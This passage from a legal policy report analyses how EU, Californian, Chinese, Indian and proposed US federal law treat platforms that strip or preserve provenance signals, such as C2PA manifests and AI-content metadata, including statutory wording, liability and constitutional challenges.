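A duty to recover missing signals is the hardest to reconcile with EU law. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court couldn't order a social network to install a system that filtered all its users' files for pirated music and films. Searching every upload for watermarks is technically similar, because the software examines everything users post. The purpose is different, since most AI-generated pictures are legal and the search would usually lead to a label rather than a block. But the first part of Article 8 refers to monitoring information in general, not just to searching for illegal content. A lawmaker could avoid the dispute by requiring hosts to preserve signals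 that are present and leaving searches for missing ones optional.

### Liability for handling signals

Platforms also have to consider whether handling provenance could expose them to lawsuits. A host generally isn't liable for users' illegal material if it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it finds out. It can lose this protection by taking an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. The DSA's recitals, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II* reproduces, contrast this role with providing a service neutrally through "merely technical and automatic processing".

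Copying a manifest into a resized picture looks like that kind of processing. The host's software would do it the same way for every file, and nobody would need to look at the picture. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice held that using technology to detect possible copyright infringement didn't by itself give a platform an active role.

The risk increases when a host makes its own statements. According to the same recitals, the protection doesn't cover information that comes from the host rather than its users. If a platform labels a genuine photograph as AI-generated, the label is the platform's statement. So is a signed manifest stating that the platform only resized a file. A cautious lawyer would therefore worry much more about interpreting a signal for the public than about passing one on.

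Recent case law, particularly the *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025, may make such lawyers more cautious. That ruling held an online marketplace responsible under data protection law for personal data in a user's advertisement. But liability is a poor explanation for why platforms began stripping metadata, since IPTC found them doing it as early as 2013.

A legal duty might even make preservation safer for hosts than a voluntary policy. Article 7 of the DSA provides that a host doesn't lose its protection solely because it takes good-faith measures to find and remove illegal content, or takes measures necessary to comply with the law. Keeping a lawful picture's manifest would clearly count as complying with the law if a statute required it, but doing so voluntarily doesn't obviously fit either category.

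### Criticism of the EU's approach

Santos and Castellanos welcome the Code's measures on metadata and removal, but criticise how little information the marks must contain. A mark must show that AI generated or manipulated the content, but details such as the name of the system, the time and the kind of edit are optional. Even a platform that preserved every mandatory mark might therefore be unable to tell its users what AI had changed. This is a good reason to specify what the marks must contain as well as to require their preservation.

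They also note that the Code requires little public reporting. Regulators will monitor what AI providers do under the mandatory measures, but nobody has to report whether a platform preserves metadata, which the Code only encourages. Outsiders will have to keep running upload tests to find out.

Slaughter and May points to a related uncertainty about who is to blame. If a provider marks a deepfake properly, but someone removes the mark and the fake spreads on a large platform, the provider could point to the removal and the platform could say it had no duty under the AI Act. The firm doubts that offering an EU label at upload would be enough to protect the platform from DSA enforcement. The provider's defence looks stronger if the platform's own software removed the mark, but that doesn't give the platform a new duty.

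### The case for leaving it voluntary

The best argument for waiting is that the technical rules are unfinished. The Code says that no single technique meets all four requirements in Article 50(2), that metadata standards need more work, and that suitable watermarking standards do not yet exist. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that a checker doesn't have to try each company's tool. A platform can hardly confirm that it has preserved a watermark it can't read. The argument for waiting is much weaker for C2PA manifests in images, which several CDNs already preserve.

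Supporters of a voluntary approach can also argue that robust watermarks make a duty to preserve provenance signals less necessary, since OpenAI's and Google's watermarks survived the September upload tests. Such watermarks may often be enough to show whether AI was used, but they don't preserve edit histories or help authenticate genuine photographs.

Reinisch objects that a growing number of labels and disclosures could overwhelm people and complicate compliance. A group of European broadcasters made a similar point in egta's *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines*, which the European Broadcasting Union also signed. The letter argues that labels on content that doesn't deceive anyone end up "eroding the very signal they are meant to convey". Both objections concern what viewers see. A host can keep a manifest inside a file without displaying anything, so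 these objections count much more against a broad labelling duty than against a preservation duty.

A voluntary code is easier to revise than a statute. The AI Office will review this one at least every two years and can update its technical measures as the standards improve. But a review can't turn the Code's encouragement to platforms into an obligation, because the Code can't go beyond the AI Act. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the AI Act or the DSA to do that.

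## What does California's ban on stripping require?

From January 1, 2027, California will forbid large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance signals from content where keeping them is technically feasible. Several social platforms were still stripping these signals from images in September 2026, which the ban will probably outlaw. The ban doesn't cover CDNs, and it doesn't define "strip", so courts may have to decide how much of the usual upload process it prohibits.

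The ban is in section 22757.3.1 of the state's Business and Professions Code. AB 853, a 2025 law by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, created the section. On September 30, 2026, before the section applied, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2713, which rewrote it, and SB 1000, which rewrote the definitions it depends on. Descriptions of the ban from before that date are therefore unreliable.

### What platforms must do

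Many of the signals result from a companion law, SB 942, which since August 2, 2026 has required AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make. SB 1000 extended this duty from systems with more than a million monthly users to any generative system open to the public in California. Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation, the disclosure must give the company, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content.

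Large platforms have to deal with these signals when they arrive. The final wording, which GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces, gives them four duties:

1. Detect provenance data that is embedded in content, attached to it or "otherwise associated with" it.
2. Show users whether that data identifies the content as made or substantially altered by generative AI, or as captured by a device such as a camera. The display must name the AI system or device.
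3. Let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link to another site, or as a separate download.
4. Don't knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload to the platform, see on it or download from it.

A platform counts as large if it had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months. The definition covers social media, file-sharing services, stand-alone search engines and "mass messaging" platforms, which let someone send content to more than 100 people at once. It may therefore cover some encrypted apps with big groups. Broadband and telecommunications services are exempt. CDNs, web browsers and news sites aren't listed, although a platform that hires a CDN may still be responsible for the copies the CDN serves. The definition doesn't specify whether the two million users must be in California, or whether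 exceeding that number in a single month is enough.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day in violation counts separately. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it. If a platform's faulty encoder counts as one violation a day, the penalty for a full year is $1.8 million, a trivial sum for a company such as Meta. If every stripped picture counts as a violation, stripping a million in one day would bring a penalty of $5 billion. A court would probably avoid that reading, because so large a fine could be unconstitutionally excessive. An order to change the encoder would matter more to a big platform than the smaller fine, and the Attorney General could probably seek one under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

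### How the ban narrowed

Lawmakers began with a broad duty to preserve everything and cut it back over two years.

| Version | Rule for provenance data | Services | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1791, early 2024 | Never remove it | Social media | None registered | Electronic Frontier Foundation, unless amended; TechNet had concerns |
| AB 1791, April 2024 | Delete personal data, keep system data | Social media | None registered | No new positions on record |
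| AB 853, March 2025 | Retain any that is available | Social media, content sharing, messaging, search, advertising networks | CITED | TechNet, CCIA |
| AB 853, May 2025 | Don't strip system data or signatures; don't retain personal data | The same, plus web browsers | CITED, Consumer Reports, Truepic and others | TechNet, CCIA, Consumer Technology Association, California Civil Liberties Advocacy |
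| AB 853 as enacted, October 2025 | Don't knowingly strip standard system data or signatures, where feasible | Social media, file sharing, mass messaging, search | As in May | As in May, plus the Recording Industry Association of America |
| AB 2713 as enacted, September 2026 | The same, extended to downloads | Unchanged | Center for AI and Digital Policy, film and music industry groups | None registered |

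Privacy objections changed the first version of the ban. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that a flat ban would stop platforms from removing metadata to protect people who upload photographs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1791 (Weber)* (2024) describes how Assemblymember Akilah Weber then proposed to split the data in two. Platforms would delete "personal provenance data", such as a name or location, and keep "system provenance data" about the device or software. If a platform couldn't separate them, it would delete both, show the system data in a label, and write that data back into the file whenever someone downloaded it. Users could have sued for up to $10,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if those were higher. AB 1791 never became law, and no later version has required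 as much of platforms.

AB 853 originally did not include the split. The same committee warned in its analysis of the March 2025 text, *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025), that "any available" data would include personal data, but added that photojournalists might want their names to stay attached. CITED, the civil society group that sponsored the bill, argued that people needed factual information about sources to judge what to trust. TechNet and CCIA, another industry group, replied that the standards were still changing and that a rule for large platforms would miss the fringe sites least likely to cooperate. They also asked whether a platform would be responsible for media it embeds from other sites, which the final law doesn't settle.

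The May text restored the split, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025) lists more supporters for it, including Truepic, which sells provenance technology and so stood to gain. The Consumer Technology Association complained that the bill "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available".

The largest cuts came on September 5, 2025, days before the final votes. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 853* (2025), the new text banned only the knowing removal of data that followed widely adopted specifications, and only where keeping the data was feasible. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) adds that the Senate dropped advertising networks from the bill and delayed the platform duties until 2027. The duty to delete personal data also disappeared. So did a ban on tools designed mainly to remove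 hidden disclosures, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) show. California still distinguishes between system and personal data, but platforms now need the distinction only to work out what they must keep.

The industry still opposed the bill after these concessions. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2025) urged senators to vote no, partly because the bill didn't specify who is liable when someone modifies content downstream.

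### What AB 2713 changed

Under the 2025 text, a platform could meet its inspection duty by letting users download the content with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners feared this would encourage piracy, according to the committee's analysis of the new bill, *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026). AB 2713 now lets platforms offer the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to other content.

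The committee also used AB 2713 to add content "downloaded from" a platform to the ban. The 2025 ban covered content "uploaded or distributed on" a platform, so a company could have argued that it did not cover downloaded copies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which had opposed AB 853, supported the change. The final votes on the bill were 40–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly (CalMatters, 2026).

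An amendment in August 2026 made the display duty safer for platforms. Earlier drafts required a platform to indicate reliably whether content came from AI, but the final text requires it to indicate whether the provenance data identifies the content as coming from AI. A platform can comply by reporting a manifest's contents accurately, even if the manifest is wrong.

### What the ban's wording covers

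**System provenance data** must be "not reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user" and concern either the content's authenticity or the type of device, system or service that made it. The statement in OpenAI's manifest that an AI model made the bridge picture clearly qualifies. A photographer's name or home coordinates don't, so a platform can still delete those. The unique identifier that SB 942 requires is harder to classify. A stranger couldn't connect it to anyone, but OpenAI might be able to match it to an account, and the definition doesn't specify who must be able to make the connection.

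**Digital signatures** have no such limit. The law defines one as a cryptographic method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the signed information, which could be a named photographer. AB 2713 excuses platforms from maintaining or displaying personal information, but that exception applies to the first three duties, not to the ban. A platform that removed a signature to protect someone's identity could therefore break the law.

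Signed manifests make this worse because one manifest can hold both system provenance data and personal data. C2PA allows a later signer to redact some statements from an earlier manifest, so a platform could often remove a name and keep the rest. A less careful company might instead argue that a manifest containing a name isn't system provenance data, and discard everything except perhaps the signature. SB 1000 may have made such disputes slightly harder to resolve by deleting the definition of "personal provenance data" and leaving only the general legal term "personal information".

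**Widely adopted specifications** have to come from an "established standards-setting body". TechInformed points out that the law doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA is the obvious candidate. IPTC and EXIF fields probably qualify too, since cameras and editing software have used them for decades. The Consumer Technology Association told senators that it had published its own standard, ANSI/CTA-2125. A court might have to ask how many companies use it. It's doubtful that a proprietary watermark such as SynthID would qualify.

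Lawmakers tried to make the rules for AI companies and platforms match. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, explained in the committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) that AI companies could lawfully use signals that platforms had no duty to read. SB 1000 now requires AI companies' disclosures to work with "widely recognized industry standards". But the platform duties still depend on specifications from a standards body, so a popular watermark could conceivably meet the requirement for AI companies without being covered by the platform duties.

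"Knowingly" could mean that a company knows its software removes provenance data in general, or that it knows a particular file contained some. The first reading would cover routine stripping, while the second might excuse most of it. The word's history favours the first. When TechNet asked for the word in a 2024 letter, it gave the example of "a bug or glitch" and accepted that companies should design their systems to preserve the data. That letter concerned AB 1791, though, so a court might give it little weight. The detection duty is a better argument, because from January a platform must look for provenance data in the content it distributes. A company that has just found a manifest can't easily claim ignorance when its encoder removes it.

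**Technically feasible** gives platforms a limited defence. In its original form, SB 942 required AI companies to include certain details only where that was "technically feasible and reasonable". The ban on stripping leaves out "reasonable", so cost alone is a weak excuse. Cloudflare and Fastly already preserve manifests through resizing, so a company the size of Meta will struggle to argue that it can't. The defence is much stronger for live streams, and fairly strong for video during the first year or so. A platform might also argue that its existing software can't preserve manifests, but a court that accepted this would reward companies for not upgrading.

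"Strip" can mean deleting something or failing to copy it. A platform could argue that it left the original untouched and only made a new, smaller file that never had metadata. But the ban protects "content" rather than files, and most people would call the resized bridge picture the same content. SB 1000 lists resizing, cropping and format conversion as "minor modifications", but that list only limits what AI companies must mark and doesn't exempt platforms.

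The ban also doesn't require a manifest to remain valid. If a platform resized a picture and copied the old manifest into it, the hard binding would be broken, but the platform would arguably comply because the data is still there. Signing a new manifest that contains the old one would be just as lawful and far more useful. The law doesn't specify whether a link to a stored manifest is enough.

The detection duty is also ambiguous, because a manifest stored in an online repository, which software can find only through a watermark, is arguably "otherwise associated with" the picture. If so, platforms would have to search for manifests missing from the file as well as read those that arrive with it. Nothing in the committee analyses suggests that lawmakers meant to require such searches, and a regulator would be wise to start with data in the file.

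### Three platforms

Suppose that the bridge picture arrives at three platforms in January 2027 with OpenAI's manifest intact.

The first platform probably breaks the law, even though its encoder drops all metadata by default and nobody there decided to remove provenance. The company knows what its encoder does, the detection duty requires it to detect the manifest, and it can feasibly copy the manifest when it re-encodes images. Its best defence is that failing to copy isn't stripping. A court should be reluctant to accept this, because the ban would then not cover the most common cause of provenance loss. The platform may still delete GPS coordinates, and it can credibly argue that preserving provenance in live video isn't feasible.

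The second platform reads the manifest, labels the post as AI-generated, saves the details in its database and serves the picture without the manifest. The label helps it meet the display duty, and a panel showing the saved details would meet the inspection duty. The ban on stripping is a separate requirement, and the platform had actual knowledge of the manifest it discarded. It could argue that it hasn't stripped the data from the content, because the data remains associated with the post. That argument is reasonable while the picture stays on the platform, especially because the inspection rules accept a display or a link. It fails once someone saves the picture, because the saved copy has neither the label nor the record. LinkedIn appeared to do much the same in early 2026, when it showed an icon beside an image that had lost its manifest.

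The third platform keeps the manifest in the pictures it displays but removes it when a user presses "download". The platform had a plausible defence under the 2025 wording, but AB 2713 removes it. Offering the provenance data as a separate download doesn't provide a new defence, because that satisfies only the inspection duty. The platform could comply by switching off downloads, since the section doesn't require it to offer them. It isn't responsible for screenshots, because the user's device creates them.

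### Constitutional objections

Nobody seems to have sued over section 22757.3.1 yet, but a lawsuit is a real risk because courts have blocked two Californian laws on election deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what users post, overrode AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. The same judge found that AB 2839, which restricted distribution of such content, violated the First Amendment. That summer, as California considered AB 853 and other technology bills, industry groups warned of similar violations. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that several lawmakers admitted their bills could face difficult court challenges.

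A platform could argue that the ban violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, and courts have also treated data as speech. The platform would say that a manifest contains statements about a picture, so a law that forces it to pass the manifest on compels it to publish those statements.

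In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the opposite view of AB 1791, reasoning that metadata about when, where and how someone made a message is incidental to the message itself. This reasoning is a little too broad, since a manifest can contain an author's own words. A legislature is also not a neutral judge of its own bill. But the ban looks defensible on narrower grounds. An encoder that drops every metadata field isn't expressing anything, and the manifest carries OpenAI's signature, so viewers have no reason to mistake it for the platform's opinion.

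The display duty is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it requires platforms to speak to users themselves. States can generally require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), however, the federal appeals court for California refused to apply that lenient standard to a law requiring platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Reporting that a file's record names ChatGPT involves much less judgment, and the August amendment strengthens the duty's defense by tying the display to what the data shows. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) includes a severability clause, so the ban could survive if a court struck down the other duties. Without the detection duty, though, it would be harder to prove that a platform knowingly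 stripped anything.

The Section 230 objection is weaker against the ban than it was against AB 2655. AB 2655 penalised platforms for leaving deceptive posts up or unlabelled. The ban concerns what a platform's own software does to a file, and it applies whether the picture is true or false. The committee made a similar point about AB 1791. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court allowed parents to sue Snapchat's owner over a speed filter because their claim concerned the company's own design, not its users' posts. A duty to label content is closer to AB 2655, which lost in court, but it doesn't require platforms to decide whether a post is deceptive or to take it down.

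### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could also override California's. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including those that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

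SB 942 is a more natural target for federal pre-emption than the ban on stripping, since it regulates AI developers directly. The ban also protects signatures from ordinary cameras, so California could argue that it is a rule about handling files and not an AI law. Whether that argument works would depend on how Congress worded any pre-emption. A statute limited to the development of AI models might leave the ban in place, while one that covered every state rule on AI-generated content would probably displace much of it.

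### Signs of preparation

There is little public evidence that platforms are getting ready. The four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested were still stripping most signals three months before the deadline. X and Instagram later changed their labelling, but those changes could help only with the display duty. Companies could have new encoders ready to switch on in January without outsiders knowing.

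Industry opposition has weakened more visibly. TechNet opposed AB 853 to the end, but it told the committee it would support SB 1000 with further amendments, and no company or trade group registered opposition to AB 2713. This suggests platforms expect to comply with the law, although they may be saving their objections for court.

The state hasn't planned for a large enforcement effort either. In 2025 its Department of Justice estimated that AB 853 would cost it about $1 million or less and require two deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary. A team of that size can't monitor every large platform's encoders, so the first cases may well depend on upload tests by journalists and researchers.

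## How do China, India and the proposed US federal law treat removal?

China and India both restrict the removal of AI labels and metadata, but neither clearly requires platforms to keep the record that an AI tool put in a file. China forbids only "malicious" removal and relies more on platforms adding their own signals. India forbids services to "enable" removal, but it is unclear whether this covers their own upload software. A US bill, the COPIED Act, would bind large platforms more strictly than California's ban does, but it has made no visible progress since senators introduced it in April 2025.

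### China's labelling measures

China's internet regulator and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the measures took effect on September 1. AGORA (2025) reproduces an English translation. AI services have to add a visible label, such as text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording, when their output could mislead the public. They also have to put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. If a service lets users download the content, the downloaded file must contain the visible label too.

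Watermarks are optional in China. In questions and answers published with its *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) explains that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in text are still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. China therefore requires the cheapest signal, file metadata, although it is also the easiest to lose.

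Platforms that distribute content have to look for that signal. Article 6 gives them a procedure for each file:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
2. If the metadata has no such label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform warns that it may be.
3. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI content.

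In all three cases, the platform must also add its own metadata to the file, stating the kind of content, the platform's name or code, and a reference number. Users must declare AI content when they publish it, and platforms must remind them to do so and give them a way to label it.

Suppose someone makes the picture of the collapsed bridge with a Chinese AI tool and posts it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social app. If the hidden label is still in the file, viewers see a definite statement that AI made the picture. If a messaging app removed the metadata before the picture was posted, a label depends on the user disclosing that AI made it or a detector flagging it. Viewers then see "may be" or "suspected" at best, and possibly no label at all.

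The third step could also spread mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags a genuine photograph as possibly AI-generated, the platform has to record that result in the file, where the next platform may find it. The measures forbid improper labelling that harms other people's lawful interests, but they give photographers no procedure for correcting an error.

Article 10 of China's labelling measures bans organisations and individuals from "maliciously" deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing the required labels, or providing tools or services that help others do so. The measures don't define "maliciously", but the word probably doesn't cover an encoder that drops metadata to save space. The ban therefore seems to target people who disguise AI content, not careless engineering.

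Article 6 partly makes up for this, because a platform that recognises AI content must add a new signal to the metadata even if its encoder discarded the old one. But the platform could apparently lose the original provider's name and reference number and still comply. A later viewer could then learn that AI made the picture but not which tool made it, much as with TikTok's downloads outside China. No article expressly requires platforms to preserve labels, although AGORA's summary describes the measures as doing so.

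A mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day as the measures and prescribes how to make the labels. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* provides an English translation. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the metadata format reserves fields that can record whether the label is intact and whether it matches the content. These fields could eventually make forgery harder, but companies can start labelling without them.

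The hidden label names the service rather than the user, although the regulator wants labelling to show who generated content as well as whether AI did. Under one exception, a provider may leave out the visible label, but not the hidden one, if the user asks and the user agreement sets out the user's labelling duties. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content.

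### Enforcement in China so far

The measures don't set a fine. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) explains that the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations under other laws. The penalty for stripping a label therefore depends on which law an agency uses.

Early evidence mostly concerns what companies did to prepare. Caixin Global (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools. Zhipu's Qingyan chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to text that users copied. The government had also begun a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025, before the labelling measures applied. (The summary of the Caixin article carries a label of its own: "AI generated, for reference only".)

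These reports don't describe a penalty for malicious removal or measure how many hidden labels survive on Chinese platforms. An upload test like those researchers have run on Instagram and YouTube would be more informative than a list of new features.

### India's rules on synthetic media

India added its rules to an existing regulation on intermediaries. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the amendments on February 10, 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* cover "synthetically generated information", which means pictures, sound or video that someone has artificially made or altered so that it appears real. The content must also show a person or event in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. The definition excludes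 text, as well as routine editing, compression and accessibility work that doesn't materially change the content.

Services that let people create, alter, publish or share synthetic media must use technical measures to stop users from making or spreading any that is unlawful. They must prominently label the rest and, as far as is technically feasible, embed "permanent metadata" or another provenance mechanism. The embedded signal must include a unique identifier and show which intermediary's system made or changed the content.

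Metadata cannot meet the requirement to be "permanent." The rules address this by adding that the intermediary "shall not enable the modification, suppression or removal" of the label, metadata or identifier. This ban does not require proof that the intermediary acted knowingly or maliciously.

How much the rule covers is uncertain. The legal publisher SCC Online reads it as forbidding platforms to let users remove or edit the signals. On that reading, an app couldn't offer a "remove AI label" button, but its own encoder might still be allowed to drop the metadata. On a stricter reading, a platform whose encoder always strips the metadata also enables its removal. The stricter reading fits the rule's purpose better, as it does with California's ban.

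Even under the stricter reading, it's unclear whether the ban covers signals added by other companies. The ban protects signals added under the preceding clause, and "the intermediary" could mean only the service that added them. OpenAI would then have to protect the metadata on the bridge picture while it was on OpenAI's service, but Instagram could argue that the ban didn't apply to its copy. Instagram could also argue, less convincingly, that a compressed picture falls within the exclusion for compression. That exclusion covers edits that leave the underlying content materially unchanged, and a fake picture is still synthetic after it's compressed.

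The duty to label synthetic media and embed metadata also excludes the most deceptive media. It applies only to media outside the list of unlawful content, which includes synthetic media that misrepresents a real-world event as having occurred, in a way likely to deceive. If the bridge picture falls into that category, the service is supposed to block it. The provider of an AI tool can't know how someone will later caption a picture, so it would be sensible to mark everything.

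### Large social media services and liability

"Significant social media intermediaries", which have at least five million registered users in India, have further duties before they publish a post. They must:

1. ask the user whether the content is synthetically generated;
2. use appropriate technical measures to check the answer, taking account of the content's format and source; and
3. label the content clearly if the declaration or the check shows that it is synthetic.

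Reading a manifest or metadata field is an obvious way to do the second step, so the rules give large platforms a practical reason to detect provenance signals. As in the EU, however, a platform can read a signal and then discard it. An explanation in the rules limits the duty to "reasonable and proportionate" technical measures, although platforms are also expected to ensure that no synthetic content appears without a declaration or label.

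India's main sanction is loss of legal protection. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act shields intermediaries from liability for users' content if they meet certain conditions, including due diligence. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July that services that break the rules lose this exemption. A large platform is deemed to have failed in its due diligence if it knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic content that violates the rules.

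The threat of losing this protection is serious when a platform carries posts that could lead to lawsuits or prosecutions. It is much weaker when the platform strips metadata from a harmless picture, because there may be no legal claim that the platform needs protection from. The amendments don't set a separate fine for removing a signal.

The government also told Parliament that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on what the service does. The duty to embed metadata applies to intermediaries, so a company that generates pictures itself, rather than merely passing on users' content, might argue that it isn't one. If the argument succeeded, the company would be free of the duty but would lose any claim to section 79 protection.

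### How the draft changed, and what critics say

India's October 2025 draft rules covered any artificially made or altered information that reasonably appeared authentic, which could have included text. They also required a visible label covering 10% of the picture. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, made five main recommendations to the ministry, and the final rules adopted one of them and part of another.

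| WITNESS's recommendation | Final rules |
|---|---|
| Limit the definition to deceptive content and exempt harmless uses of AI | Partly adopted; routine edits and accessibility tools are exempt, but satire and journalism have no express exemption |
| Delete the clause that applies existing rules on unlawful information to synthetic media | Kept |
| Give users notice and a way to appeal when a service removes content | Not added |
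| Replace the 10% label with a more flexible one | Adopted; the label must be "prominent" |
| Drop automated checking of users' declarations | Kept |

WITNESS objects more broadly that India is regulating platforms when it should spread responsibility across everyone who develops and uses AI systems. It also argues that automated detection isn't reliable enough to be legally required. That criticism is strongest for files with no provenance signal. Checking a signed manifest is much more exact, so a narrower rule could have required platforms to read existing signals without also requiring them to detect AI by other means.

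The amendments also cut the time for complying with government or court takedown orders from 36 hours to three. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reports concerns that short deadlines will make platforms rely on automated systems that remove satire and other lawful speech, and that small platforms will struggle with the cost. A reliable provenance record would help a service decide within three hours, but it can't show whether a picture is satire.

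India's rules may change again. In April 2026 MeitY proposed that visible labels stay on screen for the full duration of the content, as ThePrint reported, and extended the consultation to May 7. A clip cut from the middle of a video would then keep its label, provided the label is part of the video and not an overlay added by the app. The proposal doesn't appear to have taken effect.

Another proposal in the same package, which could matter more for metadata, would require intermediaries to follow MeitY's advisories, codes of practice and similar documents. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported in August that the ministry might bring this part into force separately. MeitY could then clarify the removal ban through an advisory, without amending the rules, but companies would be less certain what the law will require from month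 to month.

An official of the Indian Youth Congress is also challenging in court the requirement that platforms use automated tools to identify and block content. The November petition, described in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026), alleges that Meta used the opposition politician's name and photographs as keywords for blocking posts. A ruling against automated blocking wouldn't necessarily affect the ban on removing metadata.

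### The COPIED Act

The US has no federal law that generally requires platforms to preserve provenance signals. Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich proposed one on April 9, 2025, after an earlier version in July 2024. The *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*, or COPIED Act (U.S. Congress, 2025), would protect machine-readable information about the "origin and history" of digital content. It would cover text, pictures, sound and video, and protect the records on genuine photographs as well as AI marks.

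The bill has separate removal rules for people in general and for large platforms. An ordinary person would break the law only by knowingly removing, altering or disabling provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. A seller who deleted the AI provenance information from a fake product photograph could be liable, but someone who removed metadata from a family picture for privacy would not be.

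Large platforms would face a stricter rule, because the bill forbids them to remove the information whether or not they do so knowingly or deceptively. This would cover an encoder that strips metadata by default, even if nobody at the company had noticed. The rule applies to websites and apps available in the US that have at least $50 million in annual revenue, or at least 25 million monthly active users in three of the previous 12 months. That could include a large news site or messaging app as well as a social network. A CDN is less likely to qualify, since its main service isn't a website or app for the public.

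The bill would also forbid platforms to separate the information from the content "so that" users can't access it. A platform that moved a manifest into a panel beside the picture might therefore comply, since users could still read it. But the bill separately bans removal, and a court might apply the access condition only to separation. A platform that served the picture without its manifest would then violate the ban on removal, even if it showed the same panel.

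Platforms may remove provenance information only for research to improve their own security, and only where removal is necessary, proportionate and limited to that purpose. There is no exception for privacy, small thumbnails or technical difficulty. A platform that deleted a photographer's home coordinates could be liable if those coordinates were part of the provenance record. California's distinction between system and personal data would largely solve this problem.

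The platform ban would apply as soon as the bill became law, but providers of AI tools would have two years to give users the option of adding provenance information, while a public-private partnership developed standards. Because adding the information would be optional for users, someone planning to deceive people could leave it out.

Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission and state officials could sue for violations. The owner of a copyrightable work could also sue if a platform removed the work's provenance information, and could win damages, a court order and legal costs. This would give a photographer stronger private rights than a viewer deceived by a fake. Owners would have four years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have discovered it. US copyright law requires a human author, so probably nobody could bring a private claim over a purely AI-generated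 picture.

The bill's second purpose is to protect creators. It would forbid companies to knowingly train AI systems on copyrightable content that has provenance information unless the owner consents. The ban would also apply if the company knew, or should have known, that someone had unlawfully removed the information. Removing this information from a photograph would therefore leave viewers without evidence of where it came from and AI developers without notice that they needed permission.

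The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. As of June 2026, the bill tracker Congress Docket's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) listed no later action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first. Its ideas may return, because a broad AI bill released by Senator Blackburn's office in 2026 includes a title on provenance with closely matching section headings. The 2025 text doesn't expressly override state law, so platforms could have to comply with both it and California's ban.

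### Who must do what

| | China | India | US COPIED Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since September 1, 2025 | In force since February 20, 2026 | Not enacted |
| Who is bound | AI services, distributing platforms and users; the removal ban covers everyone | Intermediaries that enable people to make or share synthetic media; extra duties for large social media services | Large platforms; other people only for knowing removal that furthers deception |
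| What triggers the duty | Hidden label, user declaration or detected traces of AI | Offering such a service; for large social media services, each upload | Provenance information on any content |
| Removal that the rule forbids | "Malicious" removal, and tools for it | "Enabling" removal | Any removal by a large platform, except for security research |
| Must a platform add its own signal? | Yes, a visible label and metadata | Visible label on large social media; the metadata duty is unclear for services that only host | No |
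| Personal data | Hidden label names the service; providers keep logs of who received content without visible labels | Identifier points to the service; services must warn that they may disclose an offender's identity to a victim | No exception for removing it |
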